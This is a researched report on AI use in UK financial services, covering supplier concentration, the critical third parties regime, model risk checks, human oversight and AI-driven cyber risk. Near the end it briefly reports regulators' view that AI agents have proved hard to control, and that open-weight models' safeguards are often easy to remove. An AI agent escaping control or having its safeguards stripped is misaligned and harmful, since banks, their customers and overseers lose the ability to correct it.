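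Customers could use their own agents to earn more interest. The average US current account pays about 0.1%, while some online banks and investment platforms pay 3.3% to 5%, according to 财联社. An agent that moved $10,000 from an average account to one paying 4% would earn its owner about $390 more a year. Banks would lose some of their cheapest funding, so they have a financial motive for objecting to outside agents as well as safety concerns. Wells Fargo's chief executive said fears of a mass movement of deposits were greatly exaggerated because customers can already switch online.

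The Cloud Security Alliance's *Is Financial Services Ready for Agentic Payments* reports that 85% of respondents to its industry survey believed agents would start and carry out payments for consumers. UK firms' plans for the coming year are far more modest, but the two findings are compatible because the Alliance asked what agents will eventually do, and for consumers rather than banks.

The Mills Review expects firms to move quickly towards more autonomy but doubts that full autonomy would suit current UK rules or public attitudes. Firms can still give agents more power without making them fully autonomous. A bank could raise the largest refund an agent may pay from £25 to £100 if a year of records shows few errors, or let the agent block payments on its own while a person still approves every transfer. Neither change would necessarily add a firm to the 2%, so agents could gain considerable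 power without that figure rising.

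## How much do firms depend on outside suppliers?

Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported in 2026, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022, according to Business Quarter's *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies* (2026). Their share of systems with a high materiality rating rose from 35% to 53% in two years. A bank has less control over these systems because another company built them and can change them.

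### Firms buy more of their important systems

The share of AI systems supplied by third parties almost doubled between 2022 and 2024 but rose by only six percentage points in the next two years. The growth of operations and IT from 22% to 31% of all systems could explain nearly half of those six points. In the Bank of England's 2024 results, third parties supplied 56% of systems in that area, which implies about 27% for all other areas together. If those rates had stayed the same, the growth of operations and IT would alone have raised the overall third-party share to about 36%.

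The change among highly material systems is larger and harder to dismiss. In 2024, firms rated 16% of their third-party systems as highly material, the same share as for all systems. In 2026, about 7% of all systems are highly material, and suppliers provide 53% of those. Third-party systems make up 39% of the total, so in every 1,000 systems, about 37 of the 390 third-party ones are highly material (9.5%), compared with 33 of the 610 in-house ones (5.4%). A third-party system is therefore about 1.8 times as likely as an in-house one to be highly material.

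This calculation assumes the three percentages cover the same set of systems. They probably do, since Wraight gives both the 39% and the 7% as shares of all reported systems. An error in the 7% would change both rates but not their ratio, which depends only on the 39% and the 53%.

Part of the difference could arise because some firms buy a larger share of their systems than others. Suppose the ten heaviest users, which have 43% of all systems, build 80% of theirs and rate 3% of their systems, whether built or bought, as highly material, because many are small internal tools. To match the published totals, the other firms would have to buy 53% of their systems and rate 10% as highly material. Across the survey, third-party systems would then be 1.4 times as likely as in-house ones to be highly material, even if each firm rated the same share of its bought and built systems that way.

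The number of highly material systems rose between the two surveys, so the number from suppliers must have grown at least 1.5-fold. If the total rose by less than about 38%, the number built in-house fell.

Firms have good reasons to buy some important systems. A company that sells fraud detection to 50 banks can learn from attacks on all of them, which a bank that builds its own system can't do. Few financial firms could afford to train a large language model from scratch. In 2024 suppliers already provided 64% of the AI systems in risk and compliance, one of the areas where highly material systems were most common.

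### What firms know about the systems they buy

In 2026, 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of AI systems they had developed themselves, but only 24% reported it for third-party systems. For third-party systems, 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts. These answers concern highly material systems, according to Resultsense's analysis of the regulators' report. The 24% and 81% add up to 105%, so if they share a base, at least 5% of firms relied on vendor assurance and contracts while also reporting deep knowledge of the systems.

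Vendor assurance usually consists of documents such as security certificates, independent auditors' reports and summaries of the supplier's own tests. These can show that the supplier restricts access to its servers, keeps backups and has a procedure for outages. A contract can also let the firm inspect the supplier, and require the supplier to report incidents and pay compensation for failures.

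A supplier's test results, audit reports and compensation terms don't show how well a model works for a particular firm's customers. A fraud detector may catch 95% of fraud in the supplier's tests but far less at a bank for students, whose spending looks different. An audit report covers a past period, and the supplier may have changed the model since. Compensation may cover some of a bank's losses, but it doesn't restore service to customers whose cards have stopped working.

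After engaging with about 140 firms during 2025, the FCA called it a "challenge" for firms to assess whether suppliers' AI activities fit their own risk frameworks, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026). The Bank of England's 2026 letter on its priorities for supervising banks went further, according to techUK's *What the Bank of England’s 2026 Letter Means for UK Tech Resilience* (2026). Many of the 81% have more to do if the trade association is right that assurances from suppliers are no longer enough and that banks must be able to show that important services would continue after the failure of a critical technology supplier.

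A firm can check a supplier's model without knowing how it works inside. A lender, for example, can run the model on 5,000 old loan applications and compare its predictions with what the borrowers did. This test may tell the lender more about its risk than a description of the model's design would. The 24% figure shows how few firms have deep knowledge of the models they buy, but it doesn't measure how many have tested them. Firms do find this checking hard, and their most common governance difficulty was applying model risk rules to suppliers' models.

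In the survey, 40% of respondents named information security and operational resilience as major constraints on adopting third-party AI, and 34% named limited transparency. Yet only 27% set tougher resilience terms for AI suppliers than for other suppliers, according to Resultsense. Some of the rest may already have strict terms for every important supplier. Others may lack the bargaining power to get tougher terms, since a small building society can't rewrite a global technology company's standard contract.

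### Cloud suppliers and exit plans

Most firms rent the computers that run their AI. Firms in the survey reported 169 relationships with suppliers of cloud services and computing power, according to Resultsense, and 98% used at least one of the three largest suppliers.

| Relationships with cloud and computing suppliers | Approximate number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All reported | 169 | 100% |
| With the three largest suppliers | 134 | 79% of all |
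| Critical and hard to replace | 63 | 37% of all |
| Critical and hard to replace, with a tested exit plan | 22 | 35% of the 63 |

In about 41 relationships, a quarter of the total, a firm depends on a supplier it could not easily replace and has no tested plan for leaving. Some of these firms may have a written plan they have never tested.

A tested plan is better evidence than an untested one, but tests vary a great deal. A bank might move its fraud detector to a second supplier for a weekend and process real payments there, or it might gather its managers to talk through a failure. Neither test shows what would happen if hundreds of firms left the same supplier in the same week, when the remaining suppliers could run short of capacity.

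Switching AI suppliers can also be harder than switching storage suppliers. A bank can copy its files to another company and check that the copies are identical, but a replacement language model will answer the same question differently. The bank has to rewrite instructions, reset thresholds and repeat its tests before it can rely on the new model.

Suppliers have critical suppliers of their own, and almost 80% of firms in a survey had not checked whether their technology vendors were prepared for one of these to fail, according to CFOtech UK's *Financial firms risk disruption by neglecting supplier exit plans* (2025). Escode, which helped to run the survey, sells protection against software suppliers' failures, so it gains when firms worry about them.

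The 79% and the 73% that the Bank of England reported for the top three cloud providers in 2024 measure different things, so the six-point difference is not evidence that the cloud market has become more concentrated. The 73% was a share of the names on firms' top-three lists, while the 79% is a share of reported relationships and also covers computing power. Suppose a bank uses the three largest providers and two small ones, and lists the three largest. Those three make up 100% of its list but only 60% of its relationships.

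The trend for AI models is clearer in the 2024 survey, where the top three model providers accounted for 44% of the names that firms gave, up from 18% in 2022. The share for the top three data providers rose from 25% to 33%. Model supply was still much less concentrated than cloud supply, but its concentration was rising quickly.

### How one faulty update could reach many firms

A supplier can change a system after a firm has tested and approved it. Resultsense described 48 firms' answers on this point, and a quarter of those firms (about 12) accept suppliers' updates automatically. Even if the firms were a random sample, the true share could be from about 15% to 39% because the sample is so small.

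凤凰网 warned that one supplier's faulty update could affect several institutions at once and cause their trading systems to miscalculate risk together. The same could happen in lending, as in this hypothetical case:

1. A developer releases a new version of a language model. It is better at most tasks, but it reads figures in brackets as positive numbers. In company accounts, brackets usually mark a loss.
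2. Three software companies rent this model for tools that summarise accounts for lenders. The model changes underneath their products, but their own code stays the same, so they announce no update.
3. Forty lenders use one of the three tools. Some test every software update before they accept it, but they have received no update to test. The fault reaches them as quickly as it reaches lenders that accept updates automatically.
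4. The tools describe some loss-making companies as profitable. Staff trust the summaries and approve loans that they would otherwise have refused. Nothing crashes, so nobody raises an alarm.
5. Months later, borrowers begin to miss payments at all forty lenders. A lender that switches to another of the three tools gets the same fault.

The lenders in this example appear to have three competing suppliers, but they all depend on one model. Business Quarter pointed to this hidden dependence, which arises when different software providers use the same model or cloud service. The Mills Review also warned that the effects of a change or failure in a widely used model could spread quickly through firms and markets, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*.

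Several precautions would stop the fault or limit the damage. The software companies could stay on the old version until they had tested the new one. A lender could run the same 200 sets of accounts through its tool every night and investigate any change in the results. The developer could also release the new version to a few customers first.

A firm that refused all updates would miss fixes for security holes that attackers may already be using, and it couldn't keep the old version for ever because the developer would eventually retire it.

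### The critical third parties regime

Until July 2026, UK financial regulators dealt with these dependencies mainly through the firms they regulate. The critical third parties regime, created by the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, lets them oversee some suppliers directly. The Treasury may designate a supplier if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury usually designates suppliers on the regulators' recommendation but can do so without one, according to the FCA's *Critical third parties*.

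The regulators' rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but applied to nobody for the next 18 months, because the Treasury had not designated any suppliers. It then made regulations under section 312L of the amended act, which came into force on 13 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026). They cover four companies:

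- Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL
- Google Cloud EMEA Limited
- Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited
- Oracle Corporation UK Limited

The Treasury found that two-thirds of UK firms relied on these four suppliers, according to The Next Web's *The UK just declared Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle ‘critical’* (2026). The survey's figure was much higher, at 98% for only three suppliers, probably because the survey attracted larger firms that use more AI.

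The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA jointly oversee the four companies. The companies must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The regulators can demand information, assess resilience, and make and enforce rules for designated suppliers. They can therefore find weaknesses that no single bank could, such as a data centre that hundreds of firms unknowingly depend on. All four companies expressed support in the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, though Google's confidence was conditional on effective implementation and engagement with industry.

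The regime covers only the resilience of those supplier services that matter to the whole financial system, and designation is neither a licence nor an endorsement. Firms must still plan for failures themselves, so a bank with an untested plan for leaving Microsoft would still need to finish and test it even if Microsoft is designated.

The list of critical third parties includes no company whose main business is developing AI models. If a bank rents a language model through a designated cloud company, the regulators can examine whether the service would survive a power cut, but the regime gives them no general power to check whether the model reads accounts correctly. The rules include supply chain risk management, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, so they may affect AI developers indirectly when a cloud company resells their models, but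 not when a bank buys directly from a developer.

In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. In April it criticised the Treasury for failing to commit to that deadline, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The July designations met the request for the largest cloud companies but not for AI developers. More designations may follow, because the law doesn't limit their number. Members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium, a forum of public and private bodies, are also working on the risk of relying on a few model providers, according to the Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*.

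The European Union began designating firms earlier than the UK and has named more of them. It designated 19 technology firms in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, IBM and the London Stock Exchange Group, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). UK and EU regulators have agreed to cooperate on oversight, which should help because the same companies serve both markets.

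### Control, choice and ownership

Better oversight may make a foreign supplier more reliable, but the firm still depends on that supplier. In November 2026 techUK argued that this dependence is acceptable if firms keep control and have a choice. As Wraight noted, techUK wrote in its report that "UK financial services don’t need to own the tech stack to be sovereign." The tech stack is everything behind a service, from chips and data centres to models and applications.

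techUK's *The Sovereignty Dividend* (2026) asks how firms can keep serving customers if a supplier changes its terms, retires a model or suffers an outage. Its proposals include contract terms for the withdrawal of models and technology flexible enough for a firm to change supplier without replacing everything around it. It also wants more consistent checks on suppliers. At present a small AI company may have to answer similar security questions from 30 banks, which a global company can afford more easily. The proposals would therefore help new suppliers to compete. They also suit the large American technology companies among techUK's members, because banks could go on buying from them.

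Other groups want the UK to develop more technology of its own. UKAI, a trade body for the AI industry, called the government's approach too fragmented and asked for a unified sovereignty plan (Woollacott, *'Britain risks becoming a vassal state' without bold AI sovereignty plans*, 2026). Technology executives similarly warned the chancellor about dangerous dependence on foreign companies (Koopman, *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants*, 2026). UK technology companies would benefit from such a policy, but Starling, a bank, has made a related argument. It warned that without more investment in domestic infrastructure the UK could be "second in the queue" for AI (Koopman, *Starling warns UK risks being 'second in the queue' on AI*, 2026).

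The case for domestic supply is strongest where several foreign suppliers could fail a UK firm for the same reason. A bank with contracts at Amazon, Microsoft and Google is well protected if one of them has an outage, but much less so if computing power runs short and all three serve American customers first, or if the US government restricts exports. US law also lets American authorities request data that US providers hold anywhere in the world, as the UK cloud company Civo pointed out in a report that the House of Lords Library quoted. Civo competes with those providers, but Microsoft France's own legal director told the French Senate under oath in 2025 that he could not guarantee French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent.

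Domestic ownership has weaknesses too. A British data centre that runs an American model on imported chips still depends on foreign companies. A small national supplier may have more outages than a global one. If every UK bank moved to the same British cloud, a single failure could stop them all.

The two camps' positions are closer than their slogans. DIGIT reported that participants at a UKAI roundtable in Parliament rejected self-sufficiency and defined sovereignty as control and resilience, so that nobody could switch off critical AI systems. The law firm CMS observed that the government's adoption plan for financial services also avoids protectionism and calls for more diverse supply and more domestic capability. *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025), a report by ai@cam at Cambridge University, recommends support for open-source AI and competition policy that prevents suppliers from locking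 customers in.

A bank can gain control over the AI model it uses, without owning the developer, by running an open model on its own computers. It can keep using the model after the developer withdraws it, and the model doesn't change unless the bank installs an update. But the bank must maintain the model and pay for the computers, and it may have to accept a less capable model than the best it could rent.

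For most firms, tested exit plans are a cheaper first step than a national cloud or a British language model. According to the survey's figures, firms lack such plans for almost two-thirds of the cloud and computing relationships they describe as critical and hard to replace. Until firms can show that they could leave a supplier, the choice techUK describes is mainly theoretical. But firms also need another supplier to move to, and if every alternative is American, exit plans offer little protection against a US government decision.

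## How do firms check their AI systems?

Nearly all firms check an AI system before they start to use it, but only about half keep checking it afterwards. In the table, the 94% figure and the figures of about half come from DIGIT and describe the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire. The other figures come from Resultsense's analysis of the regulators' report.

| Stage | Control | Share of firms |
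|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards | 94% |
| Before launch | Review of the system | Over 90% |
| Before launch | Human sign-off | Over 90% |
| Before launch | Checks on the supplier | Over 90% |
| In use | Live monitoring | About half |
| In use | Tests for data leakage | About half |
| In use | Periodic review | About half |
| When something goes wrong | Incident playbook | Fewer than half |

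At least roughly 40% of firms therefore review systems before launch but don't monitor them live. This is reasonable for some firms. One whose only AI system drafts internal emails, for example, has little to monitor. But a firm with 50 systems could report monitoring while it watches only two. Monitoring costs money for as long as a system runs, unlike writing a policy, which a firm can do in a week.

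Suppose a bank wants an AI assistant to read small companies' accounts and recommend whether to lend to them. The assistant will run on a language model the bank rents from a supplier, and a loan officer will make each final decision.

### The PRA's standard for models

The main standard for checking the assistant at a large bank is the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), usually called SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. Model risk is the potential for harm from a model's errors or misuse of its output. The PRA's definition of a model allows output in words as well as numbers, so it can cover a written lending recommendation.

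SS1/23 applies to UK banks, building societies and the largest investment firms, but only if they have permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital, the cushion they must hold against losses. It doesn't apply to insurers, credit unions or the UK branches of foreign banks. According to an industry blog on Finextra, only 23 of the more than 1,300 firms that the PRA regulates were in scope in 2024, though these included the major banks. Lagan's *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23* reports that the PRA extended the standard in April 2026 to the models these firms use in stress tests, which estimate losses in a severe downturn.

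Even lenders that the standard doesn't cover routinely write its requirements into their contracts with suppliers, according to Andrew Gadsden's *PRA SS1/23 and Third-Party AVMs*, which discusses automated property valuations.

### Before launch

The bank first enters the assistant in its model inventory, a list of every model that it uses, is developing or has retired. The entry records the assistant's purpose, its known limits, the results of checks and the people responsible for them. The bank needs the inventory because it can't check a model that it doesn't know it has. Models inside purchased software, such as fraud prevention packages, count too, according to UK Finance's *Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) SS1/23*. Financial Reporter's *Lack of AI governance leaves financial services vulnerable, senior leaders warn* reports that several institutions could not identify all the AI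 tools they were using, though a vendor carried out that research.

The bank then rates the assistant's materiality and complexity, which determine how thorough and frequent later checks will be. The PRA discussed AI models with 21 firms at two meetings in October 2025. Its slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), describe a mismatch between firms' policies and their inventories. For example, a policy might rate every AI model as at least medium complexity while the inventory lists AI models as low. Such a firm can truthfully report that it has a policy, so the 94% doesn't show how many firms follow theirs.

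Next, the firm has the assistant tested by people who did not build it and have no stake in its approval. The PRA warned that the results are often too optimistic because firms run such tests on clean data. An assistant that reads neatly typed accounts correctly may fail on a crooked scan. Developers commonly set aside part of their data and test the model on it, but this can miss problems too. If all the data come from established companies, the test won't show how the assistant handles a start-up.

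Testers may also use tools that estimate how much each input affects a model's predictions. According to the PRA, these tools are likely to mislead because they assume that the inputs are unrelated. A company's turnover and its bank deposits usually rise and fall together, so a tool may attribute the effect of one to the other. Some rankings in the PRA's slides put an input second when its true rank was 35th. A bank that trusted such a ranking could give a company the wrong reason for refusing it.

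Finally, a manager or committee approves the launch. The survey's figure of more than 90% for human sign-off may refer to this step, to a person approving each decision, or to both.

### In use, and at the end

An assistant that worked at launch may get worse as the economy changes, different kinds of company apply, or the supplier updates its model. Under SS1/23, the bank sets thresholds for acceptable performance and compares results with them. It also repeats the independent tests from time to time and considers restricting the assistant if its performance falls short.

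The PRA found that firms monitored more important or complex models more often, but that their policies generally set no numerical limits. It warned that six months between checks may be too long for a model that adjusts itself. At 500 applications a week, the assistant would handle 13,000 in six months, so a fault that wrongly turned away 2% of applicants would affect 260 companies before the next check. The PRA also advised firms to track small changes, since ten minor updates may together alter a model substantially even if none is large enough to trigger a new test.

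Leakage tests check whether an AI assistant puts confidential information where it doesn't belong, such as one company's accounts in a report about its competitor. The tests need to be repeated after launch because staff may connect the assistant to more files.

An incident playbook sets out who may switch the assistant off, whom to inform and how lending will continue. The PRA suggested that firms approve a fallback model in advance and have a kill switch for extreme cases. The bank needs a fallback as well as a kill switch, because it might have too few loan officers to assess 500 applications a week by hand.

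When the bank retires the assistant, it keeps the record in its inventory. The reasons for retirement may help it choose a replacement, and it can compare the new model's results with the old one's. If the model is rented, the bank has to run this comparison before the supplier withdraws the old version.

### What the usual measures miss

Resultsense reported that 85% of firms monitor user feedback, 39% monitor customer impact and 34% monitor risk metrics. If these are shares of the firms with live monitoring, about 20% of all firms monitor customer impact and 17% monitor risk metrics. If they are shares of all firms, at least about a third collect user feedback without live monitoring.

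The bank's loan officers, who use the lending assistant, would notice if it crashed or quoted last year's figures. They would probably not notice if it gave a plausible but wrong recommendation to refuse a sound company, because the company would borrow elsewhere or not at all, and the officer would never learn that it would have repaid.

Measures of customer impact, such as complaints and approval rates, are more likely to reveal the problem. But a refused company may not know that AI was involved, and small groups are hard to track. Suppose 40 restaurants apply each month and the bank normally approves 60% of them. A drop to 50% would mean four fewer approvals, and a drop at least that large would happen by chance in about one month in eight.

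Risk metrics, such as missed payments, measure the bank's losses directly but slowly. A loan the bank should have refused may take a year to go bad, or longer in a strong economy. Refused companies cause no losses, so risk metrics can't detect wrongful refusals.

To find wrongful refusals, the bank could have a loan officer assess a random sample of applications without seeing the assistant's recommendations, then compare the officer's decisions with those recommendations. The officer will sometimes be wrong too, but the bank would know which applications to review.

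### Models that firms cannot see inside

These checks are harder when another company built the model. Wraight reported that 54% of respondents had difficulty applying model risk principles to suppliers' models, and 49% had difficulty overseeing systems that third parties provide or materially influence. Most of these firms are probably outside the scope of SS1/23. If the 54% is a share of the 105 firms, it represents about 57 firms. The 23 firms Finextra cited would make up only about 40% of that group, even if all 23 had answered and reported the difficulty.

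Under SS1/23, the bank should do three things with a supplier's model, according to the PRA:

1. Satisfy itself that the model has passed tests as demanding as the bank's own.
2. Check that the supplier's data and assumptions are relevant to the bank's business.
3. Test its own use of the model, and keep comparing the model's output with what actually happens.

The bank can do most of the third task alone, but the first two depend on information from the supplier. A developer may keep its training data and design secret so that competitors can't copy them. The bank then can't check whether the data included the accounts of small British companies or came from a country with different accounting rules. Some suppliers may not know what evidence a bank needs. Participants at a model risk roundtable summarised by Oliver Wyman (2025) said that many vendors come from outside banking and lack knowledge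 of banks' processes.

The PRA expects the documents for a model that a bank builds itself to let an outside expert reproduce its results, but those for a supplier's model need only enough detail for the bank to validate its own use. The bank can therefore rely on tests of the supplier's model's answers, but these cover only the kinds of application that the bank thinks to try.

The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that several firms thought it was no longer tenable to trace how increasingly complex AI models turn inputs into outputs. Even full disclosure would therefore not solve the whole problem of checking these systems. The firms wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system can do. Several participants also praised SS1/23 as pragmatic, and some asked for examples of good and bad practice. The FCA published such examples in *AI in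 financial services* in October 2026.

The firms' argument is convincing for large language models, since a bank could have access to every parameter in one and still not know why it recommended a refusal. But their proposal would rely mostly on monitoring, which only about half of firms report using.

### Which comparisons with 2024 are fair?

In 2024, 84% of firms had a person accountable for their AI, according to the Bank of England, and 46% only partly understood the AI they used, according to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024). Neither figure can be compared with the 2026 results to measure progress. The 94% in 2026 is the share of firms with an AI policy, which a firm can have without making anyone accountable for its AI.

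The questions about understanding also changed. The 46% figure was about firms' AI in general, while in 2026 firms answered separate questions about deep knowledge of in-house and third-party systems. A firm without deep knowledge of a system may still understand it partly or even quite well.

Comparisons within one edition of the survey are safer because the sample and wording are the same. Examples are the gap between deep knowledge of in-house systems (77%) and of third-party ones (24%), and the gap between checks before and after launch. Firms reported in both years that they understood suppliers' systems less well than their own, so that pattern doesn't depend on one sample.

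### How well does human approval work?

In the lending example, a loan officer makes the final decision. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) recommends this arrangement in a similar case, which it rates as high risk. The officer can approve or override each of the system's recommendations, taking account of circumstances such as a recent job change, and people can pause the system if they detect systematic bias. Human approval is most valuable when the person has information that the model lacks.

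People often follow a machine's recommendation too readily, a tendency called automation bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model's score did not make people's decisions more accurate. In some conditions, the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions because participants anchored on it. The same review cites an aviation study by Skitka and colleagues (1999), in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less. Dermatologists also became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

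By contrast, Stevenson (2018), which the review also cites, found that judges in Kentucky at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but then drifted back towards their earlier habits. A bank that tests its loan officers for a month may therefore learn little about how they will use the assistant after a year.

Better explanations may help reviewers. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants made parole decisions with recommendations from an AI. The cases varied in the prisoner's sex and race, among other things, and in how biased the AI was. Explanations about fairness led to fairer decisions. The experiment measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI. This measure is imperfect because someone who usually agrees with an accurate system may be reviewing it well. A bank would also need correct explanations,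 and the PRA's warning about misleading tools suggests that these are hard to produce.

None of the participants in the experiment were approving loans. A loan officer could do better than they did, because officers have training and may see which loans go bad, but could also do worse with 80 applications to clear by the evening.

Reviewers can also do harm by overruling correct recommendations. Suppose the assistant is wrong about 50 of 1,000 applications, and an officer catches and corrects 40% of these errors, or 20. If the same officer wrongly overrules just 2% of the 950 correct recommendations, that adds 19 new errors. The bank has then paid for 1,000 reviews and reduced its wrong decisions from 50 to 49.

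To find out whether its officers do better than this, the bank could slip 20 recommendations it knows are wrong into each month's work, count how many the officers catch, and correct the rest before any customer receives a decision. It could also ask officers to write down their own view before they see the assistant's. Both take time, which reduces the savings the bank wanted from the assistant.

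### Accountability without checking every decision

In May 2026, officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the global financial system, questioned human approval as a way to control AI. They suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more, according to Alexander (2026) in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*. Firms had already said at the Bank's roundtables that the rise of AI agents challenged the idea of keeping a person in the loop.

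A senior manager at a bank can already be responsible for a fraud filter without approving each payment it blocks. The head of lending could take similar responsibility for the assistant by capping the size of the loans it may decide alone, checking a sample of its decisions each week and stopping it if errors exceed a limit. This may protect customers better than having an officer approve 80 recommendations a day without reading them properly.

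But the head of lending would discover some mistakes only after they had harmed someone. A company that closes because the bank wrongly refused it a loan gains little from knowing which manager was responsible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes the same objection to oversight from a distance, where supervisors can cover many decisions but notice harm to individuals late.

Accountability also means little if the manager can't control the system. The same review describes a condition called tracing, which requires that a system's behaviour can be traced to a person who understood it and could influence it. This is hard to meet for third-party models, because few firms report knowing them deeply. A manager who doesn't know how the model works could still partly meet the condition by knowing how often the model fails and having the power to switch it off.

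For a £500 overdraft, checking a sample of decisions is probably enough, because the bank can correct a wrong refusal the next day. For a loan that decides whether a company survives, a person should examine the case, with enough time to disagree with the assistant. If the head of lending ends case-by-case approval for smaller loans, live monitoring has to catch the errors that loan officers would have caught. About half of firms don't have live monitoring.

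## What could go wrong across the financial system?

Live monitoring can show a bank that its own AI system has gone wrong, but not that forty other lenders have the same fault. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) watches for risks of this kind, which affect the whole financial system. In April 2025 it set out four ways in which AI could threaten financial stability, according to the July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026):

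- Banks and insurers use AI more in their core financial decisions.
- Traders and investors use it more in financial markets.
- Firms depend on AI suppliers whose services may fail.
- Attackers use it against firms.

Early in 2026 the committee judged that these risks were likely to increase. By July it regarded cyber risk as the most immediate.

### How firms rate the risks

Firms in the 2026 survey were also most worried about cyber risk. Asked about AI-related cyber threats exploited at scale, 57% of firms rated the risk as high or severe now, and 80% expected it to be so in the next one to three years. For dependence on critical suppliers, the share also rose by 23 percentage points, from 40% to 63%. Cyber security also ranked first in 2024.

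These ratings are opinions, and "high" has no fixed meaning. One bank may use it for an attack it expects every five years, and another for an attack it never expects but could not survive. The ratings therefore can't be turned into a probability or an expected loss.

Firms' opinions are also not independent of each other. In May 2026 the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA issued a joint statement on cyber threats from the most capable AI models, and an industry group followed with guidance in June. The survey opened in July, so some of the 80% may have been repeating what the regulators had just told them.

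A firm also sees only part of the system. A bank's security team knows how often attackers try to break into the bank's systems, but it can't see how many other banks rely on the same small software company. Firms therefore probably base their ratings of cyber threats on more direct experience than their ratings of supplier dependence.

Concern about cyber-attacks is older than the latest AI models. The Bank of England's *Systemic Risk Survey Results* (2026) reports on a separate survey, generally completed by executives in charge of risk management or treasury. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), 57 firms took part in January and February, a response rate of 66%. Of those firms, 82% named a cyber-attack among the five biggest risks to the UK financial system, and 26% named cyber risk as the biggest. The question covered every kind of cyber-attack, so the answers don't show how much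 of the worry was about AI.

In October 2026, the FCA received its second-highest monthly number of cyber incident reports in five years, 52% above the previous 18-month peak, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026). This supports the view that the threat is growing, but it is only one month of data, and the total doesn't show which attackers used AI.

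### Less time to fix flaws

Most software contains flaws that nobody has found yet. When someone reports one, the developer writes a correction, called a patch, and every firm that uses the software has to install it. Attackers can study the patch to find the flaw and then attack firms that have not installed it.

Suppose a bank takes 20 days to test and install a patch for a software flaw. If attackers need 30 days to work out how to use the flaw, the bank installs the patch ten days before they can attack. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the bank is exposed for 18 days.

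The regulators said in November that advanced AI can let attackers exploit flaws within hours or days instead of weeks or months, Financial News reported. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its original code. The model took 10 minutes and 22 seconds over a task that takes a human expert about 12 hours.

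AI can speed up defenders' work too, but they have more to do than attackers. The bank must confirm that the flaw is real, find every system that contains it, assign the repair, test the patch and install it without interrupting payments. An attacker needs only one flaw that the bank has not fixed. If 500 flaws are found in a year and the bank fixes 99% of them in time, five remain open.

The number of known flaws is also growing. By 22 May 2026 Anthropic had used its Claude Mythos Preview model to find 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, and had reported 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its usual number. These flaws existed before AI found them, so fixing them makes software safer in the long run, but firms have far more patches to install in the short run.

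Patches can cause outages even if no attacker gets in. If one patch in 100 causes an outage, a bank that installs five a month can expect an outage about every 20 months. A bank that installs 100 a month can expect one about every month.

The Bank of England described three scenarios in July. In the best, defenders fix flaws faster than attackers can use them, and the main drawbacks are constant patching and a new dependence on a few AI developers for cyber defence. In the middle scenario, large firms protect themselves, but attackers disrupt a smaller supplier, piece of software or telecoms network that many firms share. In the worst, unfixed flaws accumulate and attackers hit many firms at once, disrupting payments, trading and settlement (the final exchange of money and securities after a trade).

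Which of these happens depends partly on how soon attackers get the best models. Developers restrict access to them, but anyone can download and adapt an open-weight model, and its safeguards are often easy to remove. In July the Bank cited evidence that open-weight models might be only four to eight months behind the most advanced closed ones. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in April, so by this estimate attackers would have an open model of similar ability between August and December 2026.

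As the Bank described them in July, the AI Security Institute's tests had no active defenders, so they did not show whether the models could succeed against a well-defended bank. In the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the FPC said that AI agents and open-weight models had continued to improve. It also said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, individually and in groups, and that cyber and operational risks were becoming a more prominent threat to financial stability.

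The authorities are rehearsing such events. In October an industry group simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). An exercise in December will examine how financial authorities would coordinate if several AI-related incidents happened at once. The Bank's 2027 test of firms' cyber and operational resilience will include a scenario involving the most capable AI models.

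### The advice of 19 November

On 19 November 2026 the PRA, the FCA and the Bank of England jointly published "effective practices" for AI-related cyber risk. The practices appeared alongside a consultation on guidance about cyber risk, but they are not part of that consultation or of the regulators' formal expectations. They are not binding, although banks must still meet the existing rules on operational resilience.

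The main advice is to replace periodic patching with what the regulators call exposure management. A firm continuously monitors its systems for anything an attacker could use, including wrong settings and gaps in security, rather than, for example, scanning for known flaws once a month. It starts with internet-facing systems and works inwards. Boards should seek assurance that controls will work during an incident, not just that they are well designed.

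The regulators also encouraged automatic patching where feasible, especially "hot patching", which updates a system without interrupting service. This would shorten the 18 days of exposure in the example above. Automatic updates can also spread a supplier's mistake, so a bank could limit them to urgent security patches and test each new version of a language model before using it.

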